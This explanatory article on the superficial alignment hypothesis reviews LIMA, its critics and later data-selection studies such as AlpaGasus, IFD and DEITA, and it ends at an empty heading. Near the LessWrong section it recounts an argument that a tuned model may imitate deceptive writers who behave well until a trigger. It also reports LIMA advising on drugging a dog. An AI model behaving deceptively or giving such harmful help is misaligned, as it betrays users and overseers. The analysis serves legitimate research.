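# The superficial alignment hypothesis and instruction tuning with small datasets

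## Base models, instruction tuning and the hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a large language model acquires almost all of its knowledge and skill during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, and that the much shorter training afterwards mostly determines the format and style of its answers. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2023) introduced the name and reported turning a pretrained model into a presentable assistant with only 1,000 example prompts and answers. If the hypothesis is right, anyone with a good pretrained model and a modest number of careful examples can build a decent assistant. Otherwise, later training contributes something that so few examples can't provide.

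### What a base model does with a question

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). In pretraining, the model works through trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights (its billions of internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A *base model* has been pretrained but not tuned to act as an assistant.

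That procedure doesn't reward answering questions, and base models often fail to answer them. According to Fortune (2022), GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases of the same kind. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give several such examples in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, and it wrote three more story requests, none about a frog. When they showed it some code and asked what one of the lists was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped.

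Other base models answer and then drift off topic. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, correctly answered "George W. Bush", then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full assistant training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

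These continuations are reasonable guesses about what text comes next. Story prompts on the web often appear in lists of story prompts, and a question about code may well come from an exam paper. So a base model can contain the answer to a question and still fail to give it as a reply. Llama's continuation, for example, included the answer. Ouyang and colleagues likewise found that GPT-3 could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, but only with more careful prompting.

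Changing how a question is framed is sometimes enough to get a base model to answer it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Llama and DeepSeek base models answered questions better when each question was wrapped in a suitable template. But a model that fails to answer may lack the knowledge. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that pumpkins are strong magnets, which has the form of an answer but is false.

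The Qwen2.5 base models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were an exception in the same template experiments. They answered every question without a template. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also describes strong instruction-following in these models before any tuning. A recent base model may therefore already behave much like an assistant, so tuning it with a few examples would need to change its behavior less than if the starting point were GPT-3.

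### Fine-tuning, and two ways around it

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues the training on example prompts paired with the responses that the developer wants. With varied requests as the examples, people usually call it *instruction tuning*. The loss, the number that training tries to push down, is the same one as in pretraining, except that developers usually count it on the response alone. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens y₁ to y_T, it is the average negative log probability of the response tokens:

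loss = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the response has three tokens: "It's", "Paris", and a marker that ends the turn. (Real tokenizers might split "It's" in two.) Suppose also that the base model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.02, 0.80 and 0.05. It rarely follows a question with an answer, but once an answer has begun it usually produces "Paris", and then it tends to keep generating text instead of ending the turn. The loss is the average of the tokens' negative natural log probabilities, which are 3.91, 0.22 and 3.00, so it equals 2.38. If tuning raises the probabilities to 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.24.

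About 97% of the original loss in this made-up example comes from the opening and the stop marker, and very little from the fact, which is roughly the situation the hypothesis describes. If the question instead asks for the mayor of an obscure village, and the base model gives the right name a probability of 0.001, the loss becomes 4.61. Half of that comes from the name, and the same formula now pushes the model to memorise a new fact. The loss is calculated the same way for manner and content, so it takes experiments to find out which of the two tuning mostly changes.

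A lower loss does not guarantee better answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes through their data. The loss on held-out examples started to worsen after the first pass, but people's ratings of the answers kept improving with more passes.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains only two small matrices per layer, whose product it adds to the original weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, two matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 have 65,536 entries between them, or 0.4% as many.

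*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually comes after supervised fine-tuning. In the version Ouyang and colleagues used, about 40 contractors first wrote model answers for the fine-tuning stage. They then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the fine-tuned version. Lambert stresses that fine-tuning corrects one token at a time towards a fixed response, whereas RLHF scores whole responses and also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

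*In-context learning* doesn't change the model's weights. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Two of the researchers behind InstructGPT (OpenAI's name for its tuned models) each spent an hour looking for the best such prefix for GPT-3. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 had the best prefix they found, so the prefix closed a fair part of the gap, but far from all of it.

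### Instruction tuning before May 2023

The early instruction datasets were large. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, were compilations of public language-processing datasets with plain-language instructions added, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each for comparison with InstructGPT. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts with written answers, 33,000 with ranked answers and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage. Alpaca, an early 2023 fine-tune of Meta's LLaMA, used 52,000 examples, and Lambert says that generation of models relied on synthetic data, with only a limited number of examples from people. In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues described instruction datasets with several million examples and feedback collected over millions of interactions.

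Ouyang and colleagues' results had already hinted that the number of examples wasn't what mattered most. The GPT-3 versions trained on a million FLAN or T0 examples did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and worse than the version trained on the 13,000 written answers. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering, which are common in public datasets because they are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison may favor the smaller set, because some of its prompts came from the same platform as the test prompts, and the same team of contractors wrote its answers and judged the outputs. It shows the value of matching the training data to how the model will be used, but not how few examples would be enough.

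### The hypothesis and the claims inside it

OpenAI published an early form of the idea more than a year before LIMA. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike suggested that the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone, which is now called *elicitation*. Their reason was that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, so it could teach the model little that was new.

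That reason is weaker now. Lambert estimates that the later training of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, used about 5% of its total compute, and he expects the share to keep growing across the industry. Even a small share would be suggestive at best, since teaching a new fact may take very little compute.

Zhou and colleagues hypothesized that the "knowledge and capabilities" of a model come almost entirely from pretraining. Alignment, on their account, then teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use in its replies to people. They added a corollary that if the hypothesis holds and alignment is largely a matter of style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

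A small calculation illustrates the phrase "subdistribution of formats". Suppose a base model follows a question with a straight answer 3% of the time, and 90% of those answers are right. A user who asks once has about a 2.7% chance of getting a correct answer. Tuning that raises the 3% to 98%, and changes nothing else, raises that chance to about 88%. If only 10% of the straight answers were right, the same tuning could never raise the chance above 10%. On the strict reading of the hypothesis, tuning only changes how often the model gives a straight answer, and pretraining has already determined how often those answers are right.

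Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that the original wording leaves terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined, so supporters and critics argue past each other. They offer a formal definition based on program length. The original wording also combines three claims. The knowledge claim is that what the model knows and can do comes from pretraining. The style claim is that tuning changes little besides the format and manner of answers. The small-data claim is that a few examples are enough. Any of these can be true while another is false, so evidence for one shouldn't be treated as evidence for all, though it often is.

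The knowledge claim could be true and the small-data claim false if the base model has all the abilities but they take a great deal of work to bring out. Lambert holds something close to this view. He writes that base models determine most of the final model's potential, but he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong. One of his examples is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its second version kept most of the pretraining but changed the later training, and its average score on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48.

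The small-data claim could also be true where the knowledge claim is false. A handful of examples that repeat the name of a company's new chief executive may well teach a model that name. Few examples would then have been enough, but the knowledge would have come from tuning. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, report that suitable later training makes models better at taking in new knowledge and using it to answer questions that need several steps. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

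The style claim is also separate from the others. Tuning might add no facts and still change much more than style, for instance by getting a model to write out long working before it answers. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems leads base models to do this, and that their scores then rise on a range of other reasoning tests. Whether long working counts as a "format" is partly a matter of definition, but a change that turns wrong answers into right ones is hard to call superficial. Tuning could also change only style while the small-data claim fails, because a style that has to hold up across thousands of kinds of request may take many examples to learn.

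Vergara-Browne and colleagues list two further arguments that people make for the hypothesis. One is that LoRA and similar methods adapt a model by training under 1% of its parameters, and the other is that a good prompt can adapt a model with no training at all. The argument from prompts supports the knowledge claim better, at least when the prompt doesn't contain the answer, because the answer must then already be in the model. The argument from parameter counts is weaker because 1% of a model with seven billion parameters is still 70 million parameters, which leaves plenty of room for new facts.

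### What "alignment" means here

In much writing on AI safety, an aligned system is one that reliably pursues what people want, including in situations its developers never tested. Zhou and colleagues use "alignment" more narrowly in this hypothesis, to mean the training that makes a model respond in the style of a helpful AI assistant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say "adapted" instead of "aligned" for this reason, and keep the hypothesis's old name only because it is established.

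A usable assistant is not necessarily safe. Ouyang and colleagues described their models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe", and thought their greatest limitation was that they usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When instructed to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced *more* toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Of LIMA's 1,000 training examples, 13 had responses that partly or fully refused a harmful request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

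## The LIMA experiment: 1,000 examples judged by people

Zhou and colleagues presented LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. All the models involved are now several generations old, so the rankings below are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still reuse the 1,000 examples and the argument built on them.

### Where the examples came from

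Zhou and colleagues wanted the prompts to vary but the responses to all sound like the same helpful assistant. They took 750 examples from websites, wrote 200 themselves, and lightly edited 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks.

| Source | Examples | Mean response length (tokens) | Share of all response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
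| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit writing prompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. The full dataset, including prompts, has about 750,000 tokens. More than half of the response text LIMA was trained on came from how-to articles, and only about a tenth was carefully written by the researchers themselves.

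Stack Exchange is a family of question-and-answer sites, each on one subject, and the programming site is far bigger than the rest. To keep it from dominating the sample, the researchers drew from the sites with a "temperature" of 3, which in the usual formula means taking the cube root of each site's share. A site with 1,000 times as many questions as another is then only 10 times as likely to be selected. They took high-scoring questions and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They automatically removed answers that were under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers.

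wikiHow needed less work, because its moderators already keep the articles in a fairly uniform style. The article's title became the prompt and its body the response, with the opening "This article" changed to "The following answer". Reddit was harder, since readers there often vote for the funniest reply. The researchers picked 150 stories and poems by hand, and used another 70 Reddit questions only as test prompts, because they didn't trust the top answers.

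For the rest, the researchers split into two groups that each wrote 250 prompts. They used 200 of Group A's prompts for training examples and the other 50 to check progress during development. They removed some problematic prompts from Group B's set and used the remaining 230 for testing. Many of the written answers acknowledge the question before answering it, a pattern that improved the model in early trials.

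### Training, and picking a version by hand

The base model was Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The researchers trained it for 15 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 32 examples, or roughly 470 updates to the weights. They also added a new token to mark the end of each turn, so that the model would learn to stop without confusing this token with the end-of-text token from pretraining.

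They then had to decide which version of the model to keep. Developers often choose by *perplexity* on held-out text, which is the exponential of the average loss. (The made-up answer with a loss of 2.38 in the previous section has a perplexity of about 10.8.) On 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples, LIMA's perplexity rose as training went on, which is normally a sign that a model is memorizing its examples. But ChatGPT's grades for its responses rose too. Ouyang and colleagues had seen much the same with InstructGPT.

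Zhou and colleagues chose a version of the model by hand, from between the 5th and 10th epochs, using the 50 development prompts. This was sensible, but it added the researchers' own judgment of what a good response looks like to the human input from the 1,000 examples. The experiment then measured human judgments of the same thing.

### What the crowd workers preferred

The main test used 300 prompts: the 230 from Group B and the 70 from Reddit. Each model gave one response per prompt. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and chose whether one was significantly better or neither was. Their instructions were to imagine that they had a super-intelligent assistant and needed help with the question. GPT-4 judged the same pairs under the same instructions.

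Alpaca 65B was the researchers' own version of Alpaca, built on LLaMA 65B. DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The other three were the April 2023 versions of Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots.

| Opponent | People: LIMA wins / tie / loses | LIMA equal or preferred | GPT-4 as judge: LIMA wins / tie / loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26% | 74% | 64 / 19 / 17% |
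| DaVinci003 | 44 / 21 / 35% | 65% | 54 / 23 / 23% |
| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42% | 58% | 27 / 26 / 47% |
| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54% | 46% | 14 / 23 / 63% |
| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57% | 43% | 19 / 15 / 66% |

The judges agreed reasonably often. The researchers measured agreement on 50 shared comparisons, giving one point when two judges agreed and half a point when only one of them called a tie. Agreement was 82% between crowd workers and 78% between crowd workers and GPT-4.

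LIMA's win over DaVinci003 attracted attention because LIMA was trained without RLHF, but the margin could be due to chance. If each prompt received one verdict, LIMA won on about 132 prompts and lost on about 105, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. DaVinci003 also had a different base model, so even a clear win wouldn't show how much of the difference came from tuning. A direct test would have been to train LLaMA 65B with RLHF and compare it with LIMA.

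Only Alpaca 65B shares LIMA's base model, and the gap between the two is far too large to be chance. This is good evidence that these judges can prefer a model trained on 1,000 examples to one trained on 52,000. It doesn't show why, because the two datasets differ in many ways besides size. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers, and *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports that the examples in a cleaned copy of Alpaca are on average about a third as long as LIMA's. That difference could matter because judges often favor longer answers.

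### Grading the responses one at a time

Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 random LIMA responses on their own merits, since a response can be better than a weak model's and still not be good. They rated 25 as excellent and 19 as acceptable. The other 6 failed to do what the prompt required.

Of those 50 prompts, 43 had something related in the training data, such as another request for advice or for a letter. To test LIMA on unfamiliar requests, the researchers added 13 more prompts to the remaining 7. Of the 20 responses, 9 were excellent, 7 acceptable and 4 failures. These proportions are similar to those for the original 50 prompts, but with only 20 responses, the true share of excellent ones could be from about a quarter to two thirds.

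One prompt asked for a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin attacking a Californian power company, and LIMA wrote a passable one. None of its training examples contained a similar task, so its knowledge of Carlin and power companies very probably came from pretraining. When asked to order a pizza, LIMA wrote a placeholder where a link should be, explained how to check out, and added that it couldn't place the order itself.

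Four of LIMA's six unsafe responses to the sensitive prompts were to prompts with malicious intent. It did better when the harm was obvious, but its thirteen training examples of refusal had not taught it to detect bad intent behind an ordinary-sounding question. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, for instance, but when someone wanted to slip a neighbor's barking dog something to make it sleep, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to use it.

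### Diversity, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues tuned the smaller LLaMA 7B on different datasets to find out which features of the data mattered. They generated five responses to each test prompt, and ChatGPT graded them for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Each dataset had at least 2,000 examples because training on 1,000 was less stable with the 7B model, so whether 1,000 examples are enough depends on the base model.

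The model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples received an average grade of 3.83. Training on 2,000 wikiHow examples, which have good answers but only "how to" prompts, gave 3.49, and training on unfiltered Stack Exchange examples gave 3.33. The researchers concluded that varied prompts and good answers both help, but acknowledged that the two websites differ in other ways. The quality comparison is also confounded, because one filter removes every answer under 1,200 characters and so selects for length as well as quality.

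LIMA then increased the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 examples to 32,000, and the grades stayed roughly flat. This is the most direct evidence in the study for the small-data claim. But the extra examples all came from the same source and added little variety, so the result doesn't rule out gains from a set that is both larger and more varied.

The grading scale further limits what the result shows. ChatGPT was told to reserve the top grade for responses made easier to read by headings, bullet points or numbered lists, and its instructions didn't mention factual accuracy. A model that learned new facts from the additional 30,000 examples might well have received the same grades.

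### Thirty conversations and six formats

Each of the 1,000 examples has one prompt and one response. The researchers also tested LIMA in ten live conversations. It could often refer back to earlier turns, but in six of the conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. In one, LIMA described traveling back in time to watch the Apollo 11 landing. When asked to turn this into a story, then rewrite it, then summarize it in a sentence, it began each response with nearly the same words.

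The researchers then wrote 10 conversations, adapted 20 more from Stack Exchange comment threads, and retrained the base model on all 1,030 examples. In 10 new conversations that started from the same prompts, the share of excellent turns rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. They judged the new version significantly better in seven conversations and equal in three.

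Zhou and colleagues reasonably take the jump as a sign that the model could already understand dialogue and that the examples brought this ability out, since 30 conversations seem too few to teach it from scratch. The test was small, with ten conversations graded by the people who built the model, but the change was large.

An early version of LIMA struggled when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. After the researchers added six training examples with such prompts, the model could write a coffee-shop marketing plan with the five requested sections, although its training data contained no marketing plans.

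Both trials support the idea that tuning brings out abilities from pretraining. They also reveal a weakness in the small-data claim, since the first thousand examples were not enough for conversation and 994 were not enough for structured answers. The researchers noticed both gaps and filled them with a small number of added examples. An assistant with millions of users will get many more kinds of request, and its developer has to find each gap before fixing it.

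### A critique on LessWrong, and the replies

*MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, called the paper "straightforwardly misleading". One complaint was about ties. Zhou and colleagues' abstract reports that LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases, a figure that counts every tie in LIMA's favor. "Equivalent" meant only that the judge found neither response significantly better.

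The critic estimated what would happen if judges always had to choose. Take Claude, which won 54% of its comparisons with LIMA and lost 24%. Suppose that a judge's preference for Claude on a random prompt is a number X from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The judge picks Claude if X is above some threshold ε, picks LIMA if X is below −ε, and otherwise calls a tie. The two results then fix two points on the curve:

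(−ε − μ)/σ = −0.71, because 24% of a normal distribution lies below −0.71

(ε − μ)/σ = −0.10, because 46% lies below −0.10 and 54% above it

Adding the two equations removes ε and leaves μ/σ = 0.40. This gives a chance of about 66% that X is above zero, meaning that a judge leans at least slightly towards Claude. The result depends little on the assumption of a normal curve, since splitting the ties evenly gives Claude 65% and leaving them out gives it 69%. Against LIMA, the normal-curve method gives GPT-4 71%, Bard 55%, and DaVinci003 46%.

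The critic has a point, because the headline numbers sound better than they are. When 22% of comparisons are ties, two equally good models will each be "equal or preferred" 61% of the time, so LIMA's 46% against Claude should be compared with 61%, not 50%. The 58% against Bard is also slightly below what an even match would produce. Zhou and colleagues did not hide this, since the paper gives the full breakdown.

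*MetaAI* also objected that the paper contains no standard benchmarks, such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. One reader replied that this kind of tuning rarely changes MMLU scores, so MMLU would have been a poor measure of alignment. Another thought human evaluation was generally better than most benchmarks, because test questions leak into training data and many benchmarks are badly designed. This reader also noted that GPT-4 was the best model available, which made it a very demanding comparison.

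These are fair defenses of using human judges if the aim is to find out whether LIMA is pleasant to use. But the hypothesis is also about knowledge and capabilities, and a crowd worker may prefer an answer without noticing that it's wrong. If tuning leaves MMLU scores unchanged, reporting LIMA's score beside LLaMA's would have supported the claim about knowledge.

The choice of test prompts probably helped LIMA as well. Researchers in Group B wrote 230 of the 300, and their close colleagues in Group A wrote part of LIMA's training data. Zhou and colleagues disclose in a footnote that "significant contact" between the groups gave the two sets of prompts some shared assumptions. The commercial chatbots did not have that advantage, although their developers may have trained them on millions of real requests.

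The critic observed that the researchers gave the 30 sensitive prompts only to LIMA. Without results for Claude, Bard or GPT-4, readers cannot tell whether LIMA's 80% rate of safe responses was poor or ordinary for the time. The critic also argued that RLHF is meant to make harmful and erratic responses rare, and that a preference test barely measures how rare they are. A chatbot that gives slightly better answers but abuses the user 10% of the time could still win most comparisons. Zhou and colleagues partly concede this, writing that an adversarial prompt or an unlucky sample can often produce a weak response. Their main test used one response per prompt, so it had little chance of measuring this.

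*MetaAI* ended with a theoretical argument that the hypothesis is probably false. A base model imitates many kinds of writer, including deceptive ones who behave well until some trigger. Such a writer could also produce a thousand good responses, so fine-tuning on them can't rule out deception, whereas RLHF might. A reader answered that the hypothesis doesn't claim to eliminate bad responses. The critic replied that the argument was against the corollary that a small set of examples is sufficient, and admitted that Zhou and colleagues hadn't defined "sufficiently". The reader seems right about the hypothesis as written, given its narrow sense of "alignment". The critic's argument matters more for anyone who hopes to make a *safe* system from a few good examples.

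### The same data on other base models

In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) ran the missing benchmarks on two different base models, MosaicML's MPT-7B and MPT-30B. They tuned each on LIMA's examples and, separately, on one of two instruction sets with 56,000 to 59,000 examples. GPT-4 judged responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts and preferred the models trained on LIMA's examples. But on a collection of 34 benchmarks, including MMLU, those models did worse than the ones trained on the large sets.

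When Jha and colleagues trained on a random 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the large sets, the benchmark scores matched those from the full sets, which suggests that LIMA's small size was not what limited its benchmark scores. GPT-4 rated the responses poorly, but mixing 1,000 of these examples with LIMA's 1,000 produced good results on both tests. The large sets contain short, quiz-like answers, as the benchmarks do, while LIMA's are long and essay-like. A small dataset was therefore enough for either kind of test, provided it resembled the test.

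Training settings can matter as much as the data. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, compared LIMA's examples with the 1,000 longest in Alpaca. They tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3 on each set under 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of epochs, and used GPT-4o to judge the results. Whether Llama 2 did better with LIMA's data or Alpaca's depended on the combination. With LIMA's data alone, one combination beat another on 146 of 180 prompts.

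Moon and colleagues' best settings used 15 epochs, as Zhou and colleagues had, and training for three epochs gave clearly worse results. Moon and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tuned Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 examples. Seven of them stopped at three epochs, so some reports of what small datasets can't do may describe undertrained models. With their best settings, Moon and colleagues thought the Alpaca examples were arguably better than LIMA's. This weakens the case for LIMA's careful curation, but not the case for small datasets, since both sets had 1,000 examples.

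Jha and colleagues and Moon and colleagues both used a language model as the judge, so neither study repeats the human test. Even with newer base models, which may need less tuning, a very small set isn't always enough. *RAISE* (2025) compared ways of selecting examples for Llama 3.1 8B from the high-quality instruction data behind Tülu 3. No method beat training on the full data when it selected only 1% of the examples, but the two best methods did slightly better than the full data with 5%. The paper's explanation is that small subsets beat the full dataset most easily when much of it is poor, as in older collections, and have less to gain when nearly every example is good.

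## Choosing a small subset of a large instruction dataset

Zhou and colleagues assembled LIMA's 1,000 examples largely by hand. Other researchers soon tried to build small, good datasets with less work by automatically discarding most of a large public one. Several reported that a model trained on the remainder beat a model trained on the full dataset, which looks like strong support for the small-data claim.

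A selected subset can match or beat the full dataset for two reasons. The discarded examples may have harmed the model, in which case a large dataset of good examples might do better still. Or they may have been harmless but unnecessary, and only then is little data enough. A random subset helps to tell these cases apart because it has about the same share of bad examples as the full dataset. If it does as well as the full dataset, the extra data wasn't needed. If a selected subset beats a random one of the same size, the choice of examples matters.

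### AlpaGasus: a language model as grader

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of the responses in Alpaca's 52,002 examples on a scale of 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples (about 18%) with a grade of at least 4.5. Then they trained LLaMA 7B and 13B on these with the same settings as the original Alpaca models, so that only the data differed.

ChatGPT gave low scores to some bad examples in Alpaca. One asks for a company logo and has a placeholder instead of a response. Another asks whether a banana is animal or vegetable, and the response is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." Both got 2.0. But ChatGPT gave a sound comparison of commercial and investment banks only 4.0, on the grounds that it needed more detail. The cut-off removed that example too, so the filter was selecting for thoroughness as well as accuracy.

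GPT-4 compared the models' responses to 730 prompts from four test sets, judging each pair in both orders because language models used as judges tend to favor one position. AlpaGasus beat the full-data model on all four sets, at both sizes. Three people also compared the 13B models' responses to 160 of the prompts. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large well under 1% of the time.

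The benchmark results were closer. AlpaGasus scored slightly higher than the full-data model on three of four tests but lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with 38.8% against 40.9% at 7B and 46.1% against 47.9% at 13B. AlpaGasus was also weak at coding. The filter kept only 85 of the 718 Alpaca examples that mention a common programming language.

AlpaGasus also clearly beat models trained on 9,000 random Alpaca examples, so the choice of examples mattered. Chen and colleagues then trained models on random sets of 3,000 and 6,000 of the 9,229 good examples. Both models were worse than the one trained on all 9,229, and it took about 6,000 examples to match the original Alpaca. More good data kept helping, but lowering the cut-off to 4.0 let in 39,000 examples and removed most of the gain. When the researchers filtered a version of Alpaca with responses written by GPT-4, the model trained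 on the subset was ahead on only two of the four test sets. These results fit the idea that bad data hurts, but very little in them suggests that a small dataset is as good as a large one of the same quality.

### Instruction-following difficulty

ChatGPT's grades cost money and take no account of which model will learn from the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, used the model's own losses instead. For an instruction Q and an answer A, they defined *instruction-following difficulty* (IFD) as:

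IFD(Q, A) = loss(A | Q) / loss(A)

The numerator is the model's loss on the answer when it sees the instruction, and the denominator is its loss on the answer alone. A low score means the instruction makes the answer much easier to predict.

The earlier made-up answer "It's Paris" had a loss of 0.24 after tuning. If the model gives the answer's three tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.001 and 0.90 without the question, the loss is 3.34 and the IFD is 0.24 / 3.34 = 0.07. For a long story about a lighthouse keeper, the instruction determines the subject but few of the words, so the loss might be 2.2 with the instruction and 2.5 without it, giving an IFD of 0.88. A score above 1 means the instruction made the answer harder to predict, which suggests the answer doesn't match the instruction.

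Li and colleagues first trained LLaMA 7B for one pass on 1,000 varied examples so that it could follow instructions a little. They then scored every example in the dataset, dropped those above 1 and kept the highest-scoring of the rest. A model trained on the top 5% of Alpaca, about 2,600 examples, beat one trained on the full dataset in a human comparison on 100 prompts, with 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses. On WizardLM, a better dataset, the model trained on the top 10% had only 37 wins to 31 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

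Models trained on a random 5%, 10% or 15% of Alpaca did worse than the full-data model, so a small amount of data was not enough by itself. Undertraining may be part of the reason, because at Alpaca's usual settings 5% of the data gives about 60 weight updates, compared with 1,200 for the full set. But the model trained on the selected 5% had just as few updates and did better than the full-data model.

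"Difficulty" is a slightly misleading name for what the score measures. The most common requests in the top 5% were to write or generate a story, while those in the bottom 5% were to rewrite or edit a sentence. An edited sentence is easy to predict because most of it is already in the instruction. The rule therefore selects open-ended writing, which much of the human comparison also tested. On MMLU, the 7B model trained on the top 5% scored 36.5%, against 41.7% for the official Alpaca model, although with Llama 2 13B, training on the subset gave the slightly higher score.

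*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) uses a different version of the formula, which divides perplexities instead of losses. The cut-off at 1 means the same thing, but the ranking can change because a ratio of perplexities depends on the difference between the two losses, not their ratio.

### DEITA: complexity, quality and diversity

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, combined three criteria in a method called DEITA. They noticed that ChatGPT gives most examples similar scores when it scores them one at a time. So they took 2,000 Alpaca examples and had ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times to make it more complex, then rank and score all six versions together. They did the same for the quality of the responses. They then trained two LLaMA 7B models on these scores, one to predict complexity (c) and the other quality (q), which could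 score a large dataset cheaply.

Each example's overall score is the product:

s = c × q

An example with c = 4 and q = 5 scores 20, and one with c = 6 and q = 2 scores only 12, so a complex request with a poor response drops down the list. DEITA then goes through the examples from the highest score to the lowest. It adds an example only if its nearest neighbor among those already chosen has a cosine similarity below 0.9, measured on LLaMA 13B's internal representations, and it stops when it has enough. (The paper calls this number a distance, but the rule only produces variety if it is a similarity.)

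Liu and colleagues also tested the criteria separately on two pools, one of 300,000 examples from the training sets of strong open models and one of 100,000 from older and weaker collections, including Alpaca. They trained LLaMA 13B on 6,000 examples chosen by each rule, and GPT-4 graded the models out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations.

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
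|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| ChatGPT's accuracy grades, as in AlpaGasus | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Highest IFD | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| DEITA's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| DEITA's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |

To limit cost, ChatGPT graded only 50,000 examples from each pool. Choosing examples by these grades worked less well than choosing them at random, and IFD failed badly on the weaker pool, although both rules had worked on Alpaca alone. A rule that picks good examples from one dataset may pick strange ones from a mixture of datasets. In the weaker pool, taking the longest responses did almost as well as using DEITA's quality score.

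The full method scored 6.46 on MT-Bench with 6,000 examples from the stronger pool. Liu and colleagues report that 3,000 examples were enough to match training on all 300,000, and that scores eventually fell as they selected more. This is better evidence for the small-data claim than AlpaGasus's results, because the pool was already fairly good, but it still depends on the test. Vicuna, which has the same base model and was trained on 125,000 examples, scored slightly lower than DEITA on MT-Bench (6.39) but higher on AlpacaEval (82% against 77%), which also uses a language model as judge.

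### The thousand longest responses

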